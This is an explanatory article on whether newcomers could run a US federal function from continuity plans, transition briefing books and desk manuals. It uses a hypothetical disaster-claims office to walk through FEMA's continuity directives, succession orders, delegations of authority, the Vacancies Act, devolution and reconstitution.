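# Continuity plans, transition briefing books and desk manuals: can newcomers run a government function from them?

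## What handover documents are for, and how to tell whether they work

Organisations prepare handover documents so that their work can continue when their people change. Governments rely on three main kinds. A continuity plan sets out how an agency will keep its most important work going after a fire, an attack or a pandemic. A briefing book introduces an agency to the leaders a newly elected president appoints to run it. A desk manual tells the next person in a particular post what the job involves and how to do it. In the US federal government, presidential policy requires continuity plans and a statute requires briefing materials.

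Finding out whether a newcomer could run anything with these papers is much harder than checking that an agency has produced them.

### Three ways a function changes hands

An emergency can deprive an agency of its building, its staff or both. Agencies prepare for this with a continuity-of-operations (COOP) plan, which sets out how they will keep performing their essential functions when normal operations break down. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets the requirements in a series of Federal Continuity Directives (FCDs). FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) on essential functions defines a mission essential function (MEF) as one that directly accomplishes the agency's mission and that the agency cannot put off, even in an emergency. Much of what an agency does falls outside the directives because it can wait.

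Each essential function has a Mission Owner, the official who answers for its performance. The Mission Owner and the staff who do the work produce a business process analysis (BPA), which maps the tasks, people, systems, data and sites the function needs. The agency's continuity staff coordinate the wider plan, and FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) on programme management requires the agency's head or deputy to sign it. The plan also records who may lead and make decisions when the usual leaders are absent. An order of succession lists, in sequence, the positions whose holders may take over a leadership post. A delegation of authority gives someone the legal power, in writing, to act for an official, and sets out the limits and conditions. The agency also identifies its essential records, which people need to operate in an emergency or to protect legal and financial rights.

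The people who will use a continuity plan know in advance that they may have to. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2023), the framework document for the series, describes two main groups of them. An emergency relocation group moves to another site and continues the work there. A devolution emergency response group is already stationed at a distant site and takes over from the people at the primary site. Relocation can therefore keep the work with the people who have always done it, while devolution transfers authority and essential functions to other designated staff.

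The people who take over a function are supposed to be skilled already. FEMA's model entry for the staffing part of the analysis calls for "Four licensed civil engineers with secret clearance", with experience of road and bridge inspection, at the alternate site within eight hours. The entry doesn't explain how to inspect a bridge, because FEMA assumes that the agency can find four people who know. FEMA also allows the analysis to be less specific than the agency's standard operating procedures if it cites them and explains where to find them. Everyone with a continuity role must be trained yearly.

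An election replaces a much smaller part of the workforce. A president makes more than 4,000 appointments, about 1,200 of which need Senate confirmation, according to the *Agency Transition Guide* (2023) by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service and the Boston Consulting Group. The career civil servants stay and write the briefing book, the material an agency prepares for an incoming administration. A senior career official, the agency transition director, runs the work.

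The transition briefing book has two audiences. The first is the agency review team, which the president-elect sends in before the inauguration to gather information. Its members are not federal employees and may never be. The second is the appointees, who come later and want more information. For them, the Partnership for Public Service's *Agency “Owner’s Manual” Template* (2024) provides for a longer volume that includes the agency's historical issues and the points that oversight bodies have raised.

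The writers expect these readers to know a fair amount about politics already, and often something about the agency. In 2020 the Biden transition favoured people with civil service experience, and the Partnership records that some agencies had to tailor their materials to explain what had changed since those people last worked there. The writers also expect somebody else to do the work. The Partnership's recommended contents for the review team's binder include contacts, an organisation chart, urgent issues, the budget, relations with Congress, parking and computer access. The list has an entry on how the agency approves decisions, but none on how its staff carry out a programme from day to day.

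That omission makes sense, because the staff who carry it out have not left. Leadership posts are not left empty either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*, the Presidential Transition Act directs agencies to plan the succession for senior political positions and to prepare career officials to lead in the interim. OMB's *Implementing the Presidential Transition Act* (2024), a memorandum from the president's budget office, makes a council of transition directors responsible for ensuring that those officials are ready.

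When a single official leaves a post, that person usually writes the handover document, which may be called a desk manual, turnover folder or handover note. Cal State Channel Islands' *Desk Manuals*, a one-page guide from a Californian public university, recommends covering the main responsibilities, the yearly calendar of deadlines, step-by-step instructions for critical tasks, approval chains and the office's unwritten rules. OPM's *Sample Continuity Plan*, a form from the federal government's personnel office, describes a single position despite its title. It asks for the specific steps of each recurring task, on paper and on screen, and for the other employees who handle parts of it. A continuity plan lists who must do the work and with what equipment, while one would expect to find instructions for doing it in a desk manual.

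But a desk manual is also written for a particular reader. OPM's form has a space for the minimum qualifications of the post. USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, drew up its *Handover Memo Template* (2023) for departing officers. The template has lines for who will act in the post after the officer leaves, how many weeks of orientation and training the successor will get, and which colleagues can help with each area of work. It also has a column where the officer can explain where a task comes from and what happens if nobody does it, which successors rarely think to ask.

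So in all three cases, someone who already knows the work is available. This is sensible planning, but it makes it hard to tell how much the document itself contributes. That matters for automation, because when software does the work, there may be no trained staff to take it back. The documents would then have to provide much of what experienced colleagues provide now.

### What counts as success

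A handover succeeds when newcomers produce the required output, to standard, within the maximum tolerable downtime and without their predecessor's help. Each condition rules out a result that could otherwise be mistaken for success.

A hypothetical office of 60 people decides disaster relief claims. Each person decides 20 claims a day, so the office decides 1,200. Its maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), the longest the function can stop before its mission is unacceptably degraded, is five working days. A stoppage of that length would create a backlog of 6,000 claims. Then all 60 people leave, and 60 others who have never decided a claim replace them.

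The claims office must make 1,200 decisions a day. It also needs a standard for quality, since a team could reach that number by approving every claim unread. FEMA asks agencies to attach performance measures to each output, such as a report reaching the president within two hours of a disaster. For the claims office, the standard might be the share of decisions that survive an appeal. FEMA also asks whether the output can change during an emergency without compromising the mission. An agency could reasonably settle for 800 claims a day for a month, but it has to set that figure beforehand. Otherwise, it could call almost any result a success afterwards.

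The time limit is stricter than it looks. Suppose the newcomers start on the sixth day and manage ten claims each. They decide 600 a day while 1,200 come in, so the backlog grows by another 600 daily. Two working weeks later it has doubled to 12,000, and the function is still failing even though the office is open. Duration matters too, because FEMA expects agencies to sustain essential functions for at least 30 days, or until normal operations resume.

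A newcomer is someone who has not performed the function before, however well qualified they are. Staff who move their usual work to another building are not newcomers. Members of a devolution group may or may not be, depending on how much of the work they have already practised. Some offices arrange an overlap, in which the departing and arriving holders of a post work side by side. This is often the best choice for the office, but it spoils the test, because nobody can say afterwards whether the newcomer learned the job from the manual or from the predecessor. The same problem arises if the newcomer can phone the predecessor for help.

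The definition allows newcomers to get help from colleagues who stay, which is reasonable when only one person leaves, but this help makes the manual harder to judge. If a new examiner succeeds among 59 experienced ones, that is weak evidence that 60 new examiners could succeed with the same manual. When a whole team leaves, the whole team counts as the predecessor, including the colleagues who would otherwise have stayed to help.

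Most briefing books would fail this test, but it would be unfair to fault them for that, because they are meant to help appointees make decisions with a working agency under them. The test is for the more ambitious idea that people who do not know a function can run it from documents.

### Four grades of evidence

Few handovers come with the records the definition requires. Usually only partial evidence survives, and it falls into four grades. For the claims office, the grades might look like this, from weakest to strongest.

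| Evidence | What the office could show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | A manual on the shared drive, with this year's review date | The manual describes software that the office has replaced |
| Newcomers read it | A log in which all 60 newcomers confirm that they finished it | They cannot decide a claim where flood and neglect both caused the damage |
| People performed the function in an exercise | Substitutes decide 1,200 practice claims in a day | The old examiners wrote the practice claims and left out the awkward ones |
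| Newcomers performed it in reality | Newcomers decide 1,200 real claims a day, to standard, within five working days and without calling the old team | The handover fell in a season of unusually simple claims |

Governments most readily check whether handover documents exist. Before the 2024 election, OMB's *Guidance on Presidential Transition Planning* (2024) told agencies to certify by 1 November that they had prepared their briefing materials. The guidance also covers content. According to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, its topics include the five to ten operational matters that a new administration must deal with at once. But certification shows only that an agency finished the materials on time. The law requires briefing materials without specifying their contents, and the Partnership found that past ones varied significantly in length, coverage and usefulness. Desk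 manuals can also exist without being useful, though for more mundane reasons. Cal State Channel Islands warns against manuals that grow into "a novel no one updates", sit in a personal folder, or were written for the author's own use.

Evidence that people read the documents is better than a certificate, but it is surprisingly scarce. David Eagles, who directed the Partnership's transition centre, told the Association for Talent Development (ATD) that agencies often put great effort into organisation charts, budgets and project binders that incoming teams do not necessarily use. During the 2020–21 transition, the Department of Homeland Security kept a daily tracker of every document the incoming team requested, and typically supplied each one within 48 hours. Unlike a certificate, a request is evidence that somebody wanted the document, although it does not prove that anybody read it.

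Nextgov's *Briefing memos pull back curtains* (2008) reports advice that Marty Wagner, a former General Services Administration official, gave in a guide for new appointees. He recommended briefing books as key references but cautioned that they do not always help an executive see which issues matter most.

Exercises test performance rather than documents. FEMA requires an agency to exercise each mission essential function at least every two years, or every year if the function supports one of the eight "national essential functions" at the top of federal continuity policy. The agency must confirm that the people involved have the authority, training and resources they need, that their equipment works, and that they can reach the data and the site. It then records its findings in an after-action report.

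This is a serious requirement, but it does not call for newcomers. An agency may use any of the options in its own plan, including relocation, so the claims office could satisfy the rule by sending its 60 regular examiners to another building for the exercise. That would test the building, but not whether newcomers could do the examiners' work. The Mission Owner, who is responsible for the function, is also one of the two officials who validate the report. FEMA's evaluators can review the paperwork during their assessments every two years, which offers some check on lenient validation.

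The only direct test of a handover document is how newcomers actually perform, and even then the circumstances need a close look. A real handover in which a third of the old staff remained may be less informative than an exercise in which everyone is new and handles a full caseload. Newcomers may also fail despite an excellent manual, for example because they could not log in for a week. Anyone judging such a case would want to know how many people were new, what they could do before they arrived, how long they kept the work going, and whom they called when the manual didn't have the answer.

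## How a federal continuity plan describes a function

Federal rules on what a continuity plan must contain are unusually detailed. An agency that plans to keep deciding relief claims after a flood, for example, must show that the work is essential, list everything the work requires and estimate what could stop it. How much a newcomer could do with the plan depends on what FEMA asks agencies to include and what it lets them leave out.

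### How the rules developed

FEMA set out continuity requirements for federal agencies in a 1999 circular, Federal Preparedness Circular 65. On 4 May 2007, President George W. Bush issued a National Continuity Policy. The policy's implementation plan told agencies to plan for continuity while they developed their programmes, according to *Guidance Directives*, an archived web page on the policy. FEMA gave agencies more detailed instructions in *Federal Continuity Directive 1* (2008), which it replaced in 2012 with a new directive of the same name.

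Presidential Policy Directive 40 (PPD-40) followed in July 2016, and FEMA rewrote its directives again in 2017. *Federal Continuity Directive 1*, issued that January, required plans to include elements such as essential functions, succession, delegations of authority and essential records. A companion directive, FCD-2, explained how to identify essential functions.

Planners had long expected enough warning to move people to another site before a disaster. The White House abandoned that expectation in its Federal Mission Resilience Strategy of December 2020 and encouraged agencies to spread their staff, data and equipment across several sites in ordinary times. FEMA built this idea into its planning framework of December 2023, which sorts what a function needs into four "planning factors": staff and organisation, equipment and systems, information and data, and sites.

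In August 2024, FEMA issued two directives to put the framework into practice. The directive on programme management replaced FCD-1. The directive on essential functions replaced FCD-2 and contains the steps and forms that an agency uses to describe a function. The 2023 framework applied to agency headquarters, while the 2024 directives apply to whole agencies, although an agency's leaders still decide how far to apply the principles in regional and field offices. The wider scope matters because, as FEMA points out, agencies perform most essential functions outside headquarters.

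On 19 January 2025, the last full day of his administration, President Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy, National Security Memorandum 32. The White House mentioned it in an executive order the same day but does not appear to have published its text, so it is unclear whether it formally replaced PPD-40, the presidential policy above these directives.

Two months later, President Trump ordered a review of all national continuity policies, including the new memorandum, and gave his national security adviser 180 days to recommend changes (White House, *Executive Order 14239*, 2025). He also criticised the government's "overlapping and overbroad" categories of function and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose better ones. His examples of these categories include the two highest ranks of function in continuity policy, but not the ordinary mission essential function.

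Those deadlines fell in September 2025 and March 2026, and no published replacement seems to have followed. In August 2026, the Department of Energy's internal order on continuity programmes, *DOE O 150.1C* (2026), still listed PPD-40 and a Federal Continuity Directive among the documents "currently in circulation". The 2024 directives therefore remain the best available guide to what agencies must write.

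### Deciding which functions are essential

An agency begins by listing its major functions. For each one, FEMA asks for a basic description, the law or presidential directive that requires it, and the product or service that results. The agency then works out how long the function could stop. A function that can wait until the emergency is over is nonessential, even if it is important at other times. The agency must set a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) for every other function. It must be able to perform an essential function whenever circumstances require, though not necessarily continuously.

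Most essential functions rank as mission essential. FEMA's third mission essential function, for example, is to lead and coordinate national recovery after a disaster so that federal help reaches people in time. Primary mission essential functions rank higher, though some agencies have none. An agency must perform them continuously because one of the eight national essential functions depends on them. The national essential functions are the broad responsibilities of the whole federal government, such as defending the country, protecting the economy and recovering from attacks and disasters.

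An agency's own leaders approve its mission essential functions. For functions of the higher rank, the agency sends its case to an interagency board that FEMA manages, and the president's homeland security adviser makes the final decision. The case must explain the practical and political consequences if the function stops. Agencies must review both ranks every two years.

A real agency might treat the work of the hypothetical claims office as part of a wider recovery function, but suppose it lists the work separately. Deciding claims would then be a mission essential function. It also helps the country recover from disasters, which is a national responsibility. But the agency would struggle to justify the higher rank, because that rank requires a function to run continuously and this work can stop for a working week.

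The technicians who keep the claims system running do not decide claims, so FEMA calls their work an "essential supporting activity" rather than an essential function. Because the examiners cannot work without it, their agency must also give it a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD).

### The business process analysis, step by step

Once the agency's leaders have approved the list, the Mission Owner and the staff who do the work begin the business process analysis (BPA). FEMA divides it into 11 steps, which agencies may merge or rearrange as long as they cover everything.

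Agencies must first describe the function's output precisely, as in FEMA's example of the two-hour report to the president. Then they identify the leaders who direct the work. For each leader, the agency records a position, a location, the necessary communications and a time limit, and notes whether the person could work remotely. In FEMA's example, a deputy assistant secretary has to be at "alternate site #3", with a specified category of communications equipment, within four hours.

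The agency next records how many people it needs in each position and the knowledge, experience, licences and security clearances they must have, as in FEMA's entry for four civil engineers. For computer systems and other equipment, it records the owner, name, security classification, location and MTD. It must also identify its "high value assets", the systems and data whose loss would seriously impair its work.

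The entry for information lists the documents and data people need, where to find them and what access they require. FEMA's example is its own headquarters continuity plan, which it keeps on paper in a safe at the alternate site and electronically on a server. The agency must consult the people who use the information, because they are most likely to notice when something is missing from the list.

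The agency sets two more limits for its data. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest that data can be unavailable before the outage harms the function. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point before the disruption to which the agency can restore its data. If the claims office works an eight-hour day, it makes about 150 decisions an hour. With an RPO of one hour, a computer failure would erase at most 150 decisions. If the office backed up its data only overnight, a failure at the end of the day could erase all 1,200 of that day's decisions, even though some claimants might already have received their letters.

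The agency specifies the space, equipment and services it needs at the site. FEMA's example is an operations centre of 2,500 square feet with 12 unclassified workspaces and six secret ones. It has round-the-clock access, backup power, and lodging, food and water for 12 people for 30 days, and it must be fully operational within two hours. Staff may telework during an emergency, but the agency must still maintain a site because power and communications can fail.

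Two hours is stricter than the general requirement. An agency must be able to perform all of its essential functions, even those with a long MTD, within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan, and then keep them going for the required 30 days. The claims office can stop for five days, but a two-day RTO for its files would still break the 12-hour requirement, because examiners cannot decide claims without them.

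Another difference is that the MTD runs from the disruption, while the 12-hour limit runs from the activation of the plan. If the agency's head waited until the evening of the fifth working day to activate it, the office could reopen within 12 hours and still exceed its MTD.

The agency next lists the help it needs from within, called essential supporting activities, and its external dependencies, which include contractors, suppliers, utilities and state authorities. Each entry needs a description, a time limit and a contact. FEMA also requires the agency to tell these colleagues and partners that an essential function relies on them, because they may not know.

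In the ninth step, the agency writes a narrative of how its staff perform the function, with diagrams or other aids. It must identify when each input must arrive, when each output must be ready and whether the function could tolerate a reduced output. FEMA supplies model entries for outputs, leaders, staff, information and sites, but not for the narrative. The agency then budgets for at least 30 days of operation, and the Mission Owner and staff confirm that the analysis is accurate.

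For the claims office, the completed worksheet might look like this.

| Line on the form | The claims office's entry |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,200 decisions a day, to the agency's usual standard on appeal. In an emergency, 800 a day for up to 20 working days, with homeless claimants first |
| Leadership | Director of claims, at the alternate office or at home, with telephone and email, within four hours |
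| Staff | 60 examiners with training in the relief rules and authority to decide claims, at the alternate office within 12 hours |
| Equipment and systems | Claims system; owner: chief information officer; unclassified; runs at the agency's data centre; MTD eight hours |
| Information and data | Claim files, inspection reports and insurance records; RTO eight hours, RPO one hour. Claims manual on the shared drive, with a paper copy at the alternate office |
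| Site | 9,000 square feet of office space, with 60 workstations and a network connection, ready within 12 hours and available for 30 days |
| Essential supporting activities | Technicians maintain the claims system; mailroom staff scan letters and evidence |
| External dependencies | A contractor inspects damaged homes; insurers confirm what they have paid; the Treasury issues payments |
| Narrative | An examiner confirms the claimant's identity and address, establishes that the disaster caused the damage, subtracts any insurance payment and decides the claim. A senior examiner reviews refusals. See the claims manual, chapters 3 to 7 |
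| Budget | Pay, rent and contractors' fees for 30 days, with overtime to reduce the backlog |
| Validation | Director of claims, as Mission Owner |

Completing the form would be worthwhile even without an emergency, because the office would have to settle questions it could otherwise put off, such as who waits when it cannot decide every claim. At 800 decisions a day, the office would fall behind by another 400 claims daily, or 8,000 over 20 working days, on top of any that arrived while it was closed. It is better to rank claimants by need in advance than on the morning after a flood, though the director might prefer not to rank them at all.

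### The business impact analysis

An agency uses the business process analysis (BPA) to work out what a function needs, and the business impact analysis (BIA) to consider what could take those things away.

FEMA asks the agency to list the threats and hazards it faces and score each from 1 to 5 on likelihood, vulnerability and impact. Likelihood runs from very unlikely to very likely. Vulnerability measures how exposed the function's staff, systems, data and sites are, and impact measures how badly the event would disrupt the work. An impact of 5 means the function stops for longer than its maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), 4 means it stops but resumes within that limit, and 1 means normal operations continue.

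The MTD therefore affects the scores. A one-hour power cut could be severe for a function that can never stop but would barely affect the claims office.

The agency combines the scores in a simple equation:

Risk = Likelihood × Consequence, where Consequence = Vulnerability × Impact

The result can be anything from 1 to 125. The claims office might score three events as follows.

| Event | Likelihood | Vulnerability | Impact | Risk |
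|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood closes the building | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| A cyberattack destroys the claims data | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| All 60 examiners leave at once | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Losing every examiner scores 25, only one point more than a flood, even though the office has another building to use after a flood and nobody to replace the examiners. The scores are close because officials judged the examiners' departure "very unlikely". If they judged it "unlikely" instead, its score would double to 50 and it would become the office's greatest risk.

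The arithmetic is unreliable because the scores are ranks, so an event with a likelihood of 2 is not necessarily twice as probable as one with a likelihood of 1. FEMA calls its equation a simplified example and encourages agencies to adapt it. It also asks them to explain in writing how each event could cause the function to fail, and these explanations may well be more useful than the totals. Its suggested questions include whether the leaders have capable successors, whether both the usual staff and their alternates have the right skills, and whether everyone works at the same site. The claims office would find that it lacks alternates when it answered the question about skills.

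Once an agency has identified its risks, it can accept, avoid, share or reduce them. FEMA sets out four main ways to reduce them. Before an emergency, an agency can distribute a function across several sites or harden the existing site and systems against damage. During one, it can relocate its usual staff or devolve the function to others.

Some options help more than others, depending on the problem. Relocation would protect the claims office from a flood, but neither relocation nor hardening the building would help if the examiners had left. The office would then need other people who could decide claims, either at another of its sites or in a devolution group.

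### What the description leaves out

The narrative on the claims worksheet has two sentences about how to decide a claim and a reference to five chapters of a manual. FEMA allows such references, which makes sense because an agency that kept the same instructions in two places would have to update both, and staff might not know which version to trust.

But a BPA that relies on a manual is only as useful as the manual. None of the 11 steps requires anyone to test the cited procedures or check whether an outsider can follow them. In the final step, the Mission Owner and staff check that the analysis correctly lists the processes, tasks and resources they require. They already know how to do the work, so they may not notice a missing explanation. The claims director could validate a reference to the manual in good faith without realising that chapter 5 makes sense only to examiners.

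The staff entry has a larger gap. The "training in the relief rules" it lists might take months. Asking for people who are already trained makes sense in an emergency, since nobody could learn to examine claims properly within 12 hours. But if no trained examiners were available, the agency would learn from the worksheet only what it lacked, not how to teach anyone the job.

FEMA requires agencies to complete a data sheet for each mission essential function, separate from the BPA, that describes the function well enough for non-experts to understand what it includes. Such a reader might be a senior official who has to approve the agency's list. The sheet does not have to explain how staff perform the function, because the BPA covers that. The BPA may in turn refer to the operating procedures, so a newcomer could read both documents before finding any detailed instructions.

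An agency can add more detail, most obviously in the narrative, where a Mission Owner could include worked examples and common mistakes. But FEMA sets no minimum level of detail, and the reason it gives for the narrative is that writing it helps an agency identify and check the other entries. By tracing a claim from arrival to payment, for instance, the director might realise that the form omitted the mailroom. The narrative can serve this purpose without explaining what an examiner should do when flood and neglect have both damaged a wall.

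More detail could also make the document harder to share. FEMA warns that some information may need a new security classification once an agency combines it with other information. Newcomers might therefore need a clearance before they could read a full account of a sensitive function.

Elsewhere, FEMA recommends that an agency planning to devolve a function consider preparing job aids, standard operating procedures, desk guides and handbooks for the people who will take over. But the agency must ensure that those people have the appropriate knowledge and abilities. If the claims office chose devolution, it would have to prepare a second group of capable examiners, even if it wrote them no handbook.

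## How authority and work pass to substitutes

Even well-trained substitute examiners would need legal authority to decide claims. Otherwise, a claimant could challenge a refusal on the ground that the examiner had no right to issue it. Conversely, a deputy director might have full authority to decide claims on the first morning of an emergency without ever having decided one.

Federal continuity plans deal with power and ability largely in separate documents.

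| Document | Legal power | Ability to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Order of succession | Identifies the position whose holder takes over a post | Adds nothing directly |
| Delegation of authority | Grants particular powers and sets their limits | Adds nothing directly, though some powers go only to people with the right training |
| Staff roster and training records | Add nothing | Show who has prepared for the work |
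| Essential records | Preserve the succession order and the delegations | Provide files, procedures and instructions for finding them |
| Devolution plan | Sets out when authority moves to the distant site and when it returns | Lists the equipment and materials that the distant site needs |

### Who may take over a post

An order of succession lists positions rather than names, so it stays useful when people change jobs. FEMA requires the order to list at least three possible successors for each leadership post it covers. The order must also set out when a successor may take over and how the agency will notify the people affected. For the director of claims, the successors might be the deputy director, the chief of appeals and the manager of a regional office in Denver, in that order.

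The order of succession includes someone in Denver because a single flood or attack could put everyone at headquarters out of reach. Presidential policy sorts agencies into four categories by their responsibilities in a catastrophe. In the top two, the agency head's order of succession must, when possible, include someone who works far from the head and the other successors. FEMA also wants key posts in agencies of every category to have a distant successor when possible.

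A distant successor may know less about the work. The deputy director has presumably watched examiners decide claims, while the Denver manager may have spent years on other work. The yearly training for successors prepares them to assume a leader's authority and responsibility, but it needn't teach them to decide a claim.

### How long an acting official may serve

An agency cannot freely choose successors for its most senior posts. The Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs temporary service in most executive branch posts that require presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The act would probably not apply to the director of claims, but it could well apply to the head of the agency.

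Under the Act, the "first assistant" to the post, generally the top deputy, takes over automatically. The president may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026). Only the president can make these choices, although some courts have accepted an order of succession that a president issued in advance. Some agencies also have their own statutes on acting officials.

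*FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, from GAO, the congressional watchdog that monitors compliance, sets out how long an acting official may serve. The limit is normally 210 days from the date of the vacancy, or 300 days if the post is vacant when a new president takes office or becomes vacant within the next 60 days. An acting official may also serve while the Senate considers the president's first or second nominee, and for another 210 days if that nomination fails. These limits do not apply when the holder of the post is absent through sickness.

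The 210-day limit on acting service runs from the start of the vacancy, so replacing the acting official does not restart it. If an agency head resigned on 1 March and the president nominated nobody, an acting head could serve until about 26 September. Someone who replaced the acting head in August would face the same deadline.

After the deadline, the post must remain vacant. If it is a subordinate post, the agency head may perform the duties that the law reserves for it. If anyone else uses those powers without authority, their decision has no legal effect, and no later official can make it valid by approving it. The agency may be able to consider the matter afresh and reach the same result, according to the Congressional Research Service.

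Officials who lose the acting title can sometimes keep doing the work. In March 2018, the head of the watchdog agency reported that Nancy Berryhill, the acting commissioner of Social Security, was violating the Act. She reportedly returned to her permanent post as a deputy commissioner, but in April she signed an official notice as the person "performing the duties and functions not reserved to the Commissioner".

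Courts disagree about how much of a vacant post's work an agency can delegate. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the Federal Vacancies Reform Act covers only duties an official cannot delegate, which would leave agencies free to reassign much of the work. Another held in 2025 that an agency may not use a general power of delegation to hand over all of a vacant post's functions, because the person receiving them would in effect be the acting official. It is therefore safer for a planner to delegate a few specific duties than a whole job.

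These rules also matter outside emergencies. Major agencies must increasingly rely on acting officials to fill leadership posts, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Vacancies Guide* (2024). The guide treats choosing these officials as part of preparing for a new administration.

### What a delegation must say

Unlike succession, which puts someone into a whole post, a delegation can transfer a single power. FEMA requires an agency to state in writing exactly what authority it is granting, with any exceptions, and whether the recipient may pass it on. The agency must also specify what triggers the delegation, how it will notify people, how long the power lasts and what ends it.

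A delegation for the claims office might read:

> If the Denver office cannot reach any of the Director of Claims, the Deputy Director or the Chief of Appeals for four hours, the Regional Manager in Denver may decide relief claims of up to $50,000. The Regional Manager may pass this power to examiners on the devolution roster, but may not waive the relief rules or settle lawsuits. The power begins when the Regional Manager notifies those examiners and the agency's operations centre. It ends when the Director of Claims resumes work and confirms this in writing, or after 90 days unless the head of the agency renews it.

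Permission to pass the power on is easy to leave out, but without it the regional manager would have to decide all 800 emergency claims a day personally. A time limit of 30 days, the minimum period agencies must plan for, could be too short. If headquarters were still closed on the 31st day, the Denver examiners would have to stop work until somebody renewed their authority.

FEMA encourages agencies to delegate authority to job titles rather than named people. It makes an exception for powers that require particular training or certification, such as committing funds, signing contracts and classifying information. An agency may have to give those powers to specific individuals, in which case a newcomer to the job would not automatically inherit them.

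The agency's lawyers must help draft and revise delegations, and the officials listed in them must receive annual training on their powers and the limits of those powers. An official could learn from this training which claims they may decide without learning how to decide them.

### Where substitutes find the records

Substitutes also need the agency's information, which may be in a building they cannot enter. FEMA requires each agency to identify and protect two kinds of essential records. Emergency operating records include emergency plans, succession orders, delegations of authority, staffing assignments and related procedures. Legal and financial rights records include contracts, payroll files and Social Security records.

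The agency decides which records are essential. The claims office would presumably list its claim files, but the protections would cover its manual only if that were listed too. If the manual stayed on a shared drive that the Denver office could not open, the continuity plan's reference to "chapters 3 to 7" would be of little use.

FEMA recommends keeping several copies of essential records in different places, on more than one storage medium and in virtual storage. Succession orders and delegations must be available at every alternate site. An agency that keeps all its essential records electronically should still plan another way to access them, such as keeping paper copies on site.

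Alternate sites must also have an "essential records packet", on paper or in electronic form. It contains an inventory with the precise location of each record, instructions for obtaining keys or other means of access, and a copy of the continuity plan. It also lists the necessary hardware and software, the telephone numbers of leaders and continuity staff, and specialists who can recover damaged records.

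At least once a year, the agency must assess the risks to its essential records, including how hard they would be to recreate. The assessment must also address unfinished work. This could be awkward for the claims office, where an examiner might have written "waiting for the insurer" only in a notebook. A substitute who opened the official file would see that the claim was undecided but not why.

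### Two groups of substitutes

FEMA's 2024 directive renames the relocating group the emergency response group. FEMA also provides a sample letter for appointing members. According to the letter, department heads consider which functions must continue, whether an employee has the expertise to perform them, and whether the employee can travel quickly and has no conflicting emergency assignment. Members sign the letter to accept the role, which may keep them away for 30 days.

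For devolution, the agency must keep a roster of trained members with enough alternates, but the directive does not require them to perform the function in their ordinary jobs. A Denver group might consist of examiners who decide claims every day, or of employees who normally manage grants and have learned to decide claims.

| | Relocating group | Devolution group |
|---|---|---|
| Usual workplace | Generally the primary site | A distant site |
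| Connection with the work | Members know the function and have expertise in performing it | Members have training, but may not do the work daily |
| Main yearly training | Their own emergency tasks, plans for relocation or telework, backup communications and computer systems, access to essential records, and the return to normal operations | The devolution plan, the communications and computer systems they will use, access to essential records, and how the agency performs its essential functions once the plan takes effect |

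The general continuity training requirements also apply to the devolution group, so its members should learn their own tasks as well as the plan. Every year, they must test the necessary equipment and systems from their own site and show that they are familiar with the plans for returning to normal. The wider workforce gets an annual awareness briefing.

FEMA sets no minimum number of training hours or practice cases. A grants manager could attend a session in January, decide no claims for the next ten months and still be on the roster when a storm arrived in November. The rules ask agencies to use exercises and real emergencies to check whether their training works, so a careful agency might notice the lack of practice. It could also avoid much of the problem by giving the Denver group a few real claims to decide each week.

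Distributing the function across several cities would be more thorough, because if one office closed, people elsewhere would already have the authority and the practice. But FEMA accepts that agencies cannot distribute every operation.

### Devolution from start to finish

A devolution plan must include active and passive triggers. An active trigger is a deliberate decision by the White House or the agency's leaders. A passive trigger is a set of conditions under which staff follow the plan because an emergency has left the leaders unavailable. Suppose a storm cuts off the claims office at 8 a.m., and the Denver manager calls the three officials named in the delegation but reaches none of them. If the plan's passive trigger is four hours without contact, the manager can act at noon.

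The plan must specify how and when control passes to the distant site. The Denver manager would notify the operations centre, take on the delegated authority and pass it to the examiners on the roster. Somebody would also have to tell insurers, inspectors and the mailroom where to send documents. The agency could transfer the whole function or only part of it, such as claims from people who had lost their homes. It could also divide the work among several sites.

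The 12-hour limit for resuming essential functions also applies to devolution, so Denver would have until midnight on Monday. Denver could take over much sooner, since nobody has to travel. FEMA sees this as devolution's particular advantage for functions that can never stop, because there could be almost no downtime. An agency may also use the distant group as a stopgap while the usual staff travel to an alternate site.

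Denver would then have to keep the work going. Forty examiners who each decided 20 claims a day could produce the 800 daily decisions that the claims office would accept in an emergency. If they were out of practice and decided only 10 each, the agency would need 80 of them, more than its entire regular team. The agency should therefore base the roster on how fast the substitutes actually work, which it can find out only by having them decide claims.

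Finally, the plan must outline how responsibility will return to the primary staff. Until it does, the Denver staff must keep reporting the status of their operations. Devolution can last a long time, and the longer it does, the more Denver's examiners will know about current claims that headquarters staff do not.

### Giving the work back

FEMA calls the procedure for returning to normal operations "reconstitution". Surviving staff, replacements or both resume the agency's work at the original site, a temporary site or a new permanent one. The agency prepares for this before any emergency and carries out the recovery work alongside the emergency operation.

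Each agency must appoint a reconstitution manager and a team separate from its continuity staff. FEMA recommends that the manager have no other continuity role. This is sensible because examiners trying to decide 800 claims a day would have little time to look for an office or recruit colleagues.

After the storm, the team would assess the damage and draw up options for the agency's leaders to approve. It would report on buildings, records and staff, including whether enough people remained to resume normal operations. It would continue reporting monthly, or more often on request, until the agency had recovered. The agency could also use these reports to ask for help from the federal offices responsible for emergency management, property, personnel and archives.

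The agency must then show that it can perform all its essential functions at the new or restored site. It moves the work back in order of priority, returns records and equipment, and sends the substitutes back to their normal jobs. The claims office might start with routine claims and leave the most urgent ones in Denver until headquarters has shown that it can cope. Each delegation must also have a clear end, or two offices could both believe they have the final say on the same claim.

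Returning examiners would need to know what had happened while they were away. After 20 working days at 800 claims a day, Denver would have decided 16,000 claims, and headquarters might have to defend some of those decisions on appeal. The files would help only if the substitutes had recorded their reasons. FEMA requires a review and an after-action report once operations return to normal, but these cover the agency's response to the emergency, not the reasons for each decision.

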